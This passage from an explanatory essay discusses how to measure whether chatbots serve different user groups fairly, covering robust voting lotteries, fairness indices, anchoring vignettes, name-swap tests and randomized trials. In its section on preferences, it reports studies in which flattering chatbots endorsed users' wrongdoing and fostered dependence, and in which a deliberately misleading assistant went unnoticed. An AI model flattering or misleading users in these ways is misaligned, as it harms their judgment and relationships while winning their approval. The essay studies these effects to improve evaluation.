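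The second step is to choose a lottery, which assigns each model a probability of serving the user. If $p$ is one lottery and $q$ is a rival model or lottery, $p$ wins a share $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,p^{\top}Mq$ of comparisons. A maximal lottery makes this share as high as possible against the strongest rival:

$$\max_{p}\;\min_{q}\;p^{\top}Mq$$

The best achievable value is always 0, so a maximal lottery wins at least half of comparisons against any rival. If one model beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1. If preferences form a cycle, several models share the probability. Unlike average win rates, the lottery doesn't change when a developer enters copies of a model, except that the copies may split that model's probability.

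In the invented example of English and Spanish speakers, model 1 beats both rivals among English speakers, so their maximal lottery always picks model 1. The Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle with equal margins, so their lottery picks each model a third of the time. Pooling the groups makes the result very sensitive to their sizes. If English speakers make up 51 percent of the population, the pooled lottery always picks model 1. If they make up 49 percent, it picks models 1 and 3 about half the time each and model 2 about 1 percent of the time.

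Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which optimize for the worst case over a range of group weights:

$$\max_{p}\;\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\;\min_{q}\;p^{\top}\Big(\sum_k w_kM^{(k)}\Big)q$$

$M^{(k)}$ is the margin matrix of group $k$, and $w_k$ is the group's weight. The set $\mathcal{W}$ contains every weighting reachable by moving at most a share $\rho$ of the total weight between groups. With $\rho=0$, the result is an ordinary maximal lottery for the pooled votes. With $\rho=1$, any single group could receive all the weight, so the lottery protects whichever group has the lowest win rate.

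For the two language groups, the robust lottery with $\rho=1$ uses model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third of the time. The next table gives each lottery's win rate against its strongest opponent in each group:

| Lottery | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Always model 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Each model one third | 30% | 50% |
| Robust lottery | 40% | 40% |

No lottery can guarantee a 50 percent win rate in both groups. The robust lottery also gives users model 2 a third of the time, even though both groups prefer model 1 to model 2 in 80 percent of comparisons. It does so because model 2 protects the Spanish speakers from being outvoted when the alternative is model 3.

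The choice of $\rho$ is partly a statistical question. Khalaf and colleagues derive a value that covers the uncertainty in the estimated group shares. For four groups and about 37,000 votes, this value is about 0.02 at 95 percent confidence. Setting $\rho=1$ is a much stronger commitment, since it protects the smallest group as much as the largest, whatever their true shares.

### Results on LMArena and HUMAINE

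Khalaf and colleagues applied the method to LMArena votes from April to July 2025, covering 23 models and the four most common prompt languages. English had 26,172 votes, Polish 4,842, Russian 3,530 and Chinese 2,565.

In these votes, language groups disagreed 42 to 47 percent of the time about the five most disputed pairs of models. The published vote counts reproduce those rates if one draws two groups at random in proportion to their votes and allows the same group twice. The rate can then be at most 50 percent, which would mean an even split, so 47 percent is close to the maximum.

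But these rates come from few votes. In the most disputed pair, English speakers preferred the thinking version of Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the other three groups preferred Gemini. The pair had 54 votes in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. If the voters in every language were evenly split on a pair, all three smaller groups would disagree with the English speakers by chance about one time in eight. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so finding five pairs like this is weak evidence of real disagreement.

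The maximal lottery for the pooled votes always used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery with $\rho=1$ used Gemini 2.5 Pro 36 percent of the time, DeepSeek R1 30 percent, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick 27 percent and Claude Opus 4 the remaining 7 percent. The table gives their win rates against the strongest opponent in each group:

| Prompt language | Always Gemini 2.5 Pro | Robust lottery |
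|---|---|---|
| English | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Polish | 47.8% | 43.9% |
| Russian | 28.6% | 43.9% |
| Chinese | 33.3% | 43.9% |

The lottery raises the lowest win rate by 15 points and lowers the win rates for English and Polish speakers by about 4 points each. Some of the improvement is probably an artifact of small samples. Chinese speakers cast about ten votes per pair on average. With ten votes on each pair, a model exactly as good as its 22 rivals would usually win two or fewer against at least one of them. Khalaf and colleagues' smoothing turns two wins in ten into a win rate of 25 percent. Gemini's low win rates in Chinese and Russian could therefore arise even if speakers of those languages liked it as much as any other model.

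Khalaf and colleagues also ran a more convincing test on votes they had set aside. As $\rho$ increased, the lowest group win rate still rose, while win rates for the best-served groups fell slightly. The lottery's overall win rate was about 6 points lower on the set-aside votes than on the original votes with $\rho=0$, but only about 2 points lower with $\rho=1$. Spreading the probability over several models seems to protect against both chance results and real differences between groups.

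The same pattern appeared in the HUMAINE data, in an analysis of 15 models with groups defined by ethnicity. White participants supplied 14,266 votes, Black participants 4,134, Asian participants 3,359 and participants of mixed ethnicity 1,392. On new votes, the robust lotteries again raised the lowest group win rate and modestly lowered the win rates of the other groups.

On the LMArena votes used to compute the robust lottery, no rival wins more than about 56 percent of comparisons against it in any of the four language groups, so no group is heavily outvoted. But the lottery doesn't have majority support in every group against every rival, and it doesn't protect minorities within a group or speakers of other languages. Adding groups can only weaken the guarantee on rivals' win rates or leave it unchanged, so a developer who reports results for fewer groups may appear to have a fairer system.

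The guarantee also doesn't mean that the groups benefit equally. Three groups have the same win rate in the table because, at the best compromise, raising the rate for any of them would lower it for another. Their members may still differ in how much they lose when the lottery assigns them a model they like less. Win rates also only compare models with one another, so Chinese speakers could have the same 44 percent guarantee even if every model wrote poor Chinese.

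### Fairness measures in training papers

Some researchers who train models for several groups use scores for each group in place of win rates. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* studies federated training, in which each group's preference data stays with the group and only reward scores reach the central server. It reports the lowest group score and a fairness index:

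$$FI=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{q\in X}\frac{1}{1+(\sigma_q/\mu_q)^2}$$

For each question $q$ in the set $X$, $\mu_q$ is the average of the groups' scores and $\sigma_q$ is their standard deviation. If two groups score 0.9 and 0.6 on every question, the index is 0.96. If both score 0.3, it is 1, although both groups are worse off. In the study, several versions of the model likewise had an index of 1.00 with an average score of only about 0.28 on a measure of how often the model reproduced a group's exact ranking of survey answers.

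The index and the lowest score can also favor different training methods. The researchers trained a model to rank answers and scored it on exact rankings. Rewarding the model according to the lowest group score gave an index of 0.99 and a lowest score of 0.28. Giving lagging groups more weight gave a lower index (0.97) but a better lowest score (0.31). The second method is the better choice if the goal is for the worst-off group to do as well as possible.

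The fairness index requires more comparability than maximin does. Because it divides by the average, it needs a meaningful zero, a requirement Roberts calls ratio-scale comparability. Suppose the model's predictions are 0.05 away from one group's answers and 0.10 away from another's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The index is 0.90 when computed from these distances, but 0.999 when computed from closeness scores of 0.95 and 0.90 for the same predictions.

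*APPA* (2026), a later paper by the same team, gives extra weight to groups with low scores but returns to a plain average once the index reaches 0.99. Two groups whose scores average 0.9 can differ by 0.18 on every question and still reach that threshold. The method improved the lowest group score by up to 28 percent compared with plain averaging, and in most tests its average score was higher than that from training only for the lowest-scoring group. The lowest score is easier to defend than the index as evidence about the worst-off group, but using it still assumes that an equally close match with a group's survey answers is worth the same to every group.

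Giving every group the same resources doesn't guarantee equal gains either. In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported that 13 demographic groups gained unequally from training, although groups on the same dimension had equal training budgets. Democrats and Republicans, for instance, each had 28,170 training examples drawn from the same questions. Zhao and colleagues call the gains for each group a diagnostic and "not a fairness verdict". One group's opinions may have been further from the model's to begin with, or its members may have agreed less with each other.

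Zhao and colleagues also found side effects that the gains don't measure. They showed the models posts by people whose behavior an online community had judged wrong, and measured how much the models affirmed these people. Training on Democrats' opinions made three of the four base models affirm them more, while training on Republicans' opinions made all four affirm them less. Zhao and colleagues don't treat either change as a benefit or a harm, because affirming people less isn't necessarily better or worse for them.

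## Measuring benefit without a reference model

People sometimes prefer the answer that is worse for them. When they do, a group's win rate can rise while its members become worse off, even if the judges belong to the group and the reference model serves everyone equally well. Showing that a model benefits groups fairly therefore also requires evidence that doesn't come from choices between models.

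### When people prefer answers that don't help them

The most thorough experiments concern flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the writer in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed the writer's behavior or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot set up to either endorse or disapprove of what they had done.

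In the live conversations, people who talked to the flattering chatbot felt about 25 percent more in the right than the others did and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. In the imagined disputes, the flattering replies affected judgment more, raising people's sense of being right by 43 to 62 percent.

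The study has no win rates because each participant saw only one kind of reply, but we can use the ratings to estimate what they might have been. In the live experiment, the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points on a seven-point scale. If they followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the flattered group would give a higher rating than one from the comparison group about 59 percent of the time. That is as high as most of the win rates in the MaxMin-RLHF experiment.

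The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm than the live conversations, which were about real conflicts where nobody could check who was right. Some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from people disliking disapproval. The experiments measured intentions right after a single exchange.

Cheng and colleagues found no personal trait that significantly changed how much people liked flattery. But in one experiment, flattery shifted people's view of their own behavior more if they had a positive attitude toward AI. A flattering model could therefore do more harm to a group that trusts AI more, even if its win rate is no higher in that group than in others.

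Confidence can mislead people too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. They asked crowdworkers to look for errors, then carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more in authoritative answers. By the researchers' count, the cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more.

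Answers that people found more assertive also received higher quality ratings (correlation 0.68). This could partly be because good answers sound more assertive. In a separate test of 900 answers, factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals did. The models tested are now old, and current ones make fewer mistakes, but people still can't penalize mistakes they don't notice.

Length and a chatty style may have similar effects. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study of programming questions in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, yet people preferred them to human answers 39 percent of the time. The researchers attributed this to the wordy, conversational style of ChatGPT's answers. People still usually chose the human answer, so style only partly made up for the errors.

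*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) shows that people may barely notice when an AI assistant misleads them. Participants answered questions about videos with an AI assistant's help. In the last round, the researchers secretly replaced some participants' assistant with one that gave wrong answers. When people hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, the accuracy of their answers fell to around 20 percent, but participants' confidence hardly changed. If one group has less time or expertise to check answers, it could be misled more often without this appearing in its win rates.

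A better product can also fail to bring a matching benefit to the person who made it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students wrote an essay and then took a test of what they had learned. The table shows how far those who used AI scored above the control group, in standard deviations:

| Main use of AI | Essay | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and editing | 1.50 | 0.29 |
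| Explaining concepts | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.58 |

Someone comparing the essays would strongly prefer those from the first kind of use to those from the second, although students learned about the same amount from both. The students chose how to use the AI, so the three groups may also have differed in other ways.

Preferences can match measured benefit. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), 69 percent of participants named language models among their preferred resources for learning, compared with 40 percent for textbooks, and people with access to the models also did better on the exam. Preferences are probably least reliable when users can't check an answer or when the useful answer is unpleasant to hear.

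### Adaptive preferences

A person's preferences can also be a poor guide to benefit because of what that person has learned to expect. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, the philosopher Jon Elster called preferences adaptive when people unknowingly lower their desires to match what is available. He distinguished this from deliberately deciding to want less, which he thought could be reasonable.

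Sen's best-known example is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one widow in forty did. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect little, not that they were healthier. Martha Nussbaum later wrote about women in southern India who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water but seemed to feel no anger about it until they learned from a government program what they were entitled to.

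Adaptation could make people easier to please with small improvements, and it could also change the questions they ask. A Yoruba speaker who has found that chatbots can't explain a tenancy agreement in Yoruba may stop asking about such things and use the chatbot only for greetings and short translations. If researchers collect prompts from actual use, they will compare the models on the tasks that still work, and neither model will lose votes for failing at the rest.

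These examples give researchers a reason to ask people what they have stopped using chatbots for, though they come from health and poverty and don't show that chatbot users adapt in the same way.

A serious objection to correcting for adaptive preferences is that overriding what people say they want can itself be unfair. The person who decides which preferences to discount usually comes from outside the group. Poor people, women and religious minorities are more likely than others to have their choices explained away. If a developer decides that older people only think they prefer short answers, it treats them with less respect than the younger users whose choices it accepts.

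The objection is much stronger for disagreements about values than for mistakes about facts. Someone who picks a confident answer about a medicine presumably believes it is correct, so a developer who marks the answer down for giving the wrong dose is serving that person's own aim. But someone who wants advice consistent with their religion may fully understand the alternative and still reject it. Researchers can often tell these cases apart by pointing out the errors and asking people to choose again.

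Nussbaum's solution was to judge societies by what people are able to do, and leave them free to decide whether to do it. In her example, a person who has plenty of food may still choose to fast. For chatbots, this would mean checking that a model can give every group accurate and detailed answers, while letting users ask for something shorter or simpler. A developer could then find that a group is badly served without telling its members they want the wrong things.

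### Ratings and anchoring vignettes

A rating is the easiest measure to collect that doesn't need a reference model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked users of several chatbots how satisfied they were on a five-point scale. Free users of ChatGPT gave it an average of 3.72 and paying users 3.87, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers rated Claude at 4.07 and ChatGPT at 3.73, but only 14 developers rated Claude and 33 rated ChatGPT.

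Surveys like this miss people who have stopped using the product. Suppose two groups of 100 people try a chatbot. Ten people in the first group and 50 in the second dislike it and stop using it. They would rate it 2, and everyone else would rate it 4. A survey of current users would give an average of 4 in both groups, but the average for everyone who tried it is 3.8 in the first group and 3 in the second.

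People also use rating scales differently. In 2004, Gary King and colleagues proposed correcting for this with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of other people's experiences. Each person rates their own experience and then rates the vignettes on the same scale. Since everyone reads the same vignettes, differences in how groups rate them indicate differences in how the groups use the scale.

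For a chatbot, the descriptions could be about people who asked how to renew a permit. The ratings in this example are invented:

| What people rated, from 1 to 5 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Their own experience | 3.5 | 4 |
| The chatbot described the wrong permit | 1 | 2.5 |
| The steps were right, but the deadline was missing | 3 | 4.5 |
| The answer was complete and correct | 5 | 5 |

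Group B rates its own experience higher than group A rates its own. But group B places its experience below an answer with a missing deadline, while group A places its experience above one, so group A is better served relative to the vignettes. King and colleagues found a similar reversal in a survey about politics. People in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico reported, but the order changed once the researchers compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of the vignettes.

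The method assumes that people apply the same standards to themselves as to the people in the vignettes, and that every group understands the vignettes in the same way. The first assumption would fail for one of Sen's widows if she considered a fever normal for herself but a sign of illness in somebody else. The second would fail if people in one group could lose their right to stay in a country because of a missing deadline, while people in the other would only get a small fine.

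Vignettes also can't correct for errors that people don't notice. The participants whose video assistant gave them wrong answers would probably have rated it highly whatever standard they used.

### Accuracy on matched questions

Counting correct answers doesn't depend on what people notice. A researcher can give a model equally difficult questions for each group and compare the shares it answers correctly. This gives each group a level on a common scale without requiring a reference model or knowledge of anyone's choice sensitivity.

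The cleanest version keeps the question the same and changes only who it is about. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui et al., 2025) did this with multiple-choice questions about medical cases, varying the patient's gender and ethnicity. It converted the differences in accuracy into a score from 0 to 1, where higher means more equal. GPT-4.1 scored 0.36, making it less consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 0.64. Across its tests, which also covered areas such as law and hiring, *HALF* found that a model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its fairness.

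The medical test is better evidence of how models treat patients than of how they treat users, because a doctor of any background could ask about any of these patients. To compare groups of users, researchers would have to vary how the question is asked, for example by writing it in each group's language or usual style.

A bigger limitation is that accuracy covers only questions with a right answer. A model could be equally accurate for two groups and still write letters that sound natural to one group and stilted to the other. Even on questions with a right answer, equal accuracy doesn't mean equal benefit, because a wrong answer harms someone more if they have no other way to find the right one.

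### Swapping the user's name

Researchers can compare open-ended answers across groups by sending a model the same request from users with different names. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They define "first-person fairness" as fairness toward the person using the chatbot, rather than toward someone it evaluates, such as a job applicant. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats because it stored details from earlier conversations.

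The researchers took about 1.1 million first messages from real conversations and sorted them into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code. They then generated answers as if the user had a typically female or male name, or a name associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans. GPT-4o compared the answers by scoring their quality, looking for harmful stereotypes, and searching for any other consistent differences.

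One request was for "5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of answers depended on whether the user was called Ashley or Anthony, but the difference disappeared when "some" replaced "5".

A single pair of answers can look stereotyped by chance, because ChatGPT doesn't always give the same answer. Suppose that it suggests education half the time and engineering half the time, whatever the name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another quarter it will be the other way around. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the second rate from the first:

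$$H=P(\text{stereotyped pair})-P(\text{reversed pair})$$

In this example $H$ is zero, as it should be when the name makes no difference.

"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" found no statistically significant differences in response quality between genders or races for GPT-4o-mini, the model it studied most closely. For all six models, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent across random English requests. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks, reaching more than 2 percent when the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories. Rates were roughly 3 to 12 times higher before reinforcement learning.

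Other differences were smaller. According to GPT-4o, the answer to the woman used simpler language in 52.1 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

The reliability of these results depends on GPT-4o's judgment. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings for gender stereotypes, but only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users. The low rates for gender are therefore much better established than the low rates for race. The correlation was also low, at 0.48, for judging which of two answers used simpler language.

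Name swapping is also a pairwise comparison, in which a single judge compares the model's answer to one group with the same model's answer to another. This removes the main problem with an ordinary reference model, which may serve one group better than the other. A win rate of 50 percent means equal treatment, at least according to the judge. It doesn't show how good the answers are, since the model could be giving both groups equally poor ones.

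The method also misses any difference that doesn't come from the name. Eloundou and colleagues point out that people in different groups write differently and ask about different things. If a model gives worse answers to less fluent English, for example, swapping Emily for Lakisha in a fluent request won't reveal it. All the prompts were in English, and the study didn't cover age or income. The result is good evidence that ChatGPT rarely treated people differently because of their names, but much weaker evidence that it served the groups equally well.

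### Outcomes measured in trials

Randomized trials come closest to measuring benefit, because they can compare what happens to people who use a model with what happens to people who don't. Both groups take the same test, so researchers can see each group's scores as well as the gain from using the model.

How much people benefit can differ from what they report about their experience. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that access to an AI tool raised what students learned but had no detectable effect on how they rated the course or instructor. The estimated effect on satisfaction was −0.11 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.31 to 0.10. A university that looked only at course evaluations would have seen no reason to adopt the tool.

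A trial can also show who benefits. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classrooms to use a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs, and teachers designed and led the lessons. The other classrooms continued as usual. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini.

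Students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher at the end, with a 95 percent interval from 0.03 to 0.49. That is roughly the difference between the 50th and the 60th percentile. The interval is wide because the researchers assigned whole classrooms, and there were only 48. The estimate adjusts for the Gemini classrooms having started slightly behind. Without that adjustment, it was 0.22 and could have been chance.

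Stronger students gained more. The estimated effect grew by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation in a student's starting score:

| Starting score in mathematics | Estimated gain from Gemini |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.25 |
| One standard deviation below average | 0.06 |

Gemini therefore widened the gap. When two students in the same school and grade had starting scores one standard deviation apart, their final scores differed on average by about 0.19 in ordinary classrooms and about 0.38 in the Gemini classrooms. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that educational technology often widens such gaps and say they hope to develop tools that narrow them.

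A win rate could not have shown this, because students can't observe how much they would have learned in a different lesson. They can only say which lesson they enjoyed more. Teachers in every focus group described how enthusiastic their students were, and some said that students rushed to class. If the researchers had asked students whether they preferred lessons with or without Gemini, strong and weak students might well have chosen Gemini equally often. Even a difference between their win rates would have shown only that one group liked the Gemini lessons more consistently.

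The trial also compared groups by gender and grade. The estimated gain was 0.31 for girls and 0.23 for boys, a difference well within the margin of error. The effect was −0.08 in grade 7 and 0.35 in grade 8. The grade 7 figure is statistically significant by the usual method, but that method tends to understate uncertainty when there are few classrooms, and this figure comes from only 16. Concluding that grade 8 benefited more is safer than concluding that Gemini harmed grade 7.

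Trials, however, are slow and expensive, and models change while a trial is running. Gemini moved to a new version six weeks into this one. The result also reflects the combined effect of the model, teachers, lesson plans and paired work, so it doesn't show how much the model contributed. Somebody also has to choose which outcome to measure. A mathematics test doesn't measure whether students became more curious or more dependent on help, and the groups might disagree about how much each of these matters.

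### A reporting template

Each measure has different weaknesses, so a developer can learn more by reporting a few of them together than by refining one. For every group, a useful report would give the win rate, how well the reference model serves the group, how accurate the judge is for it, and at least one absolute measure of how well the new model serves it.

Suppose a developer wants to replace a chatbot that helps people with official forms. It has a language model judge 5,000 comparisons for each of two groups, and people from each group judge 600 of the same kind. It also asks 1,000 people in each group to complete a form with the old chatbot and another 1,000 to do so with the new one. All the figures are invented, with 95 percent margins of error where they matter:

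| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate according to the judge | 56% | 56% |
| Judge's agreement with people in the group | 90% | 65% |
| Win rate corrected for the judge's errors | 57.5% ± 2 | 70% ± 7 |
| Forms completed correctly with the reference model | 80% ± 2 | 50% ± 3 |
| Forms completed correctly with the new model | 84% ± 2 | 60% ± 3 |

The first row suggests the new model is equally good for both groups. The next two show that group B prefers it much more strongly than the judge could detect. (The correction assumes the judge is equally likely to err in either direction. For group B, the 600 human votes alone would give a more precise figure, with a margin of about 4 points.) Taken alone, these three rows might suggest that the new model serves group B better than group A.

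The last two rows show that people in group B are still 24 points less likely to complete the form correctly. The gap was 30 points with the old chatbot, so it seems to have narrowed by 6, but the margin of error on that change is almost as large. The developer can fairly say the new model helps both groups and group B remains much worse served. It should be more cautious about saying the gap is closing.

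The report should also describe who was in each group, where the prompts came from and how ties were counted. Narrower groups make each estimate less certain, as Wu and Bodhwani note. If the developer split each group in the example into ten, the margin of error on each share of forms completed would more than triple.

The developer should choose the absolute measure before seeing any results, preferably with people from the groups concerned. Otherwise it could try several measures and publish the one with the smallest gap. Form completion is a good measure for this chatbot because people use it to complete forms and someone can check the result. For a chatbot that gives personal advice, the developer might have to use ratings with vignettes and follow up weeks later to ask whether the advice helped.

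The preference and the absolute measure may conflict. If group B's win rate were 70 percent but its share of correct forms had fallen from 50 to 45 percent, averaging the two into one score would hide the most important result. The developer should publish both and examine the incorrect forms. If confident mistakes had misled people, the developer could show them the errors and ask them to choose again. If they still preferred the new model, perhaps because it was quicker or more polite, they would have a real reason for their choice, and the developer would have to discuss the trade-off with them before deciding for them.
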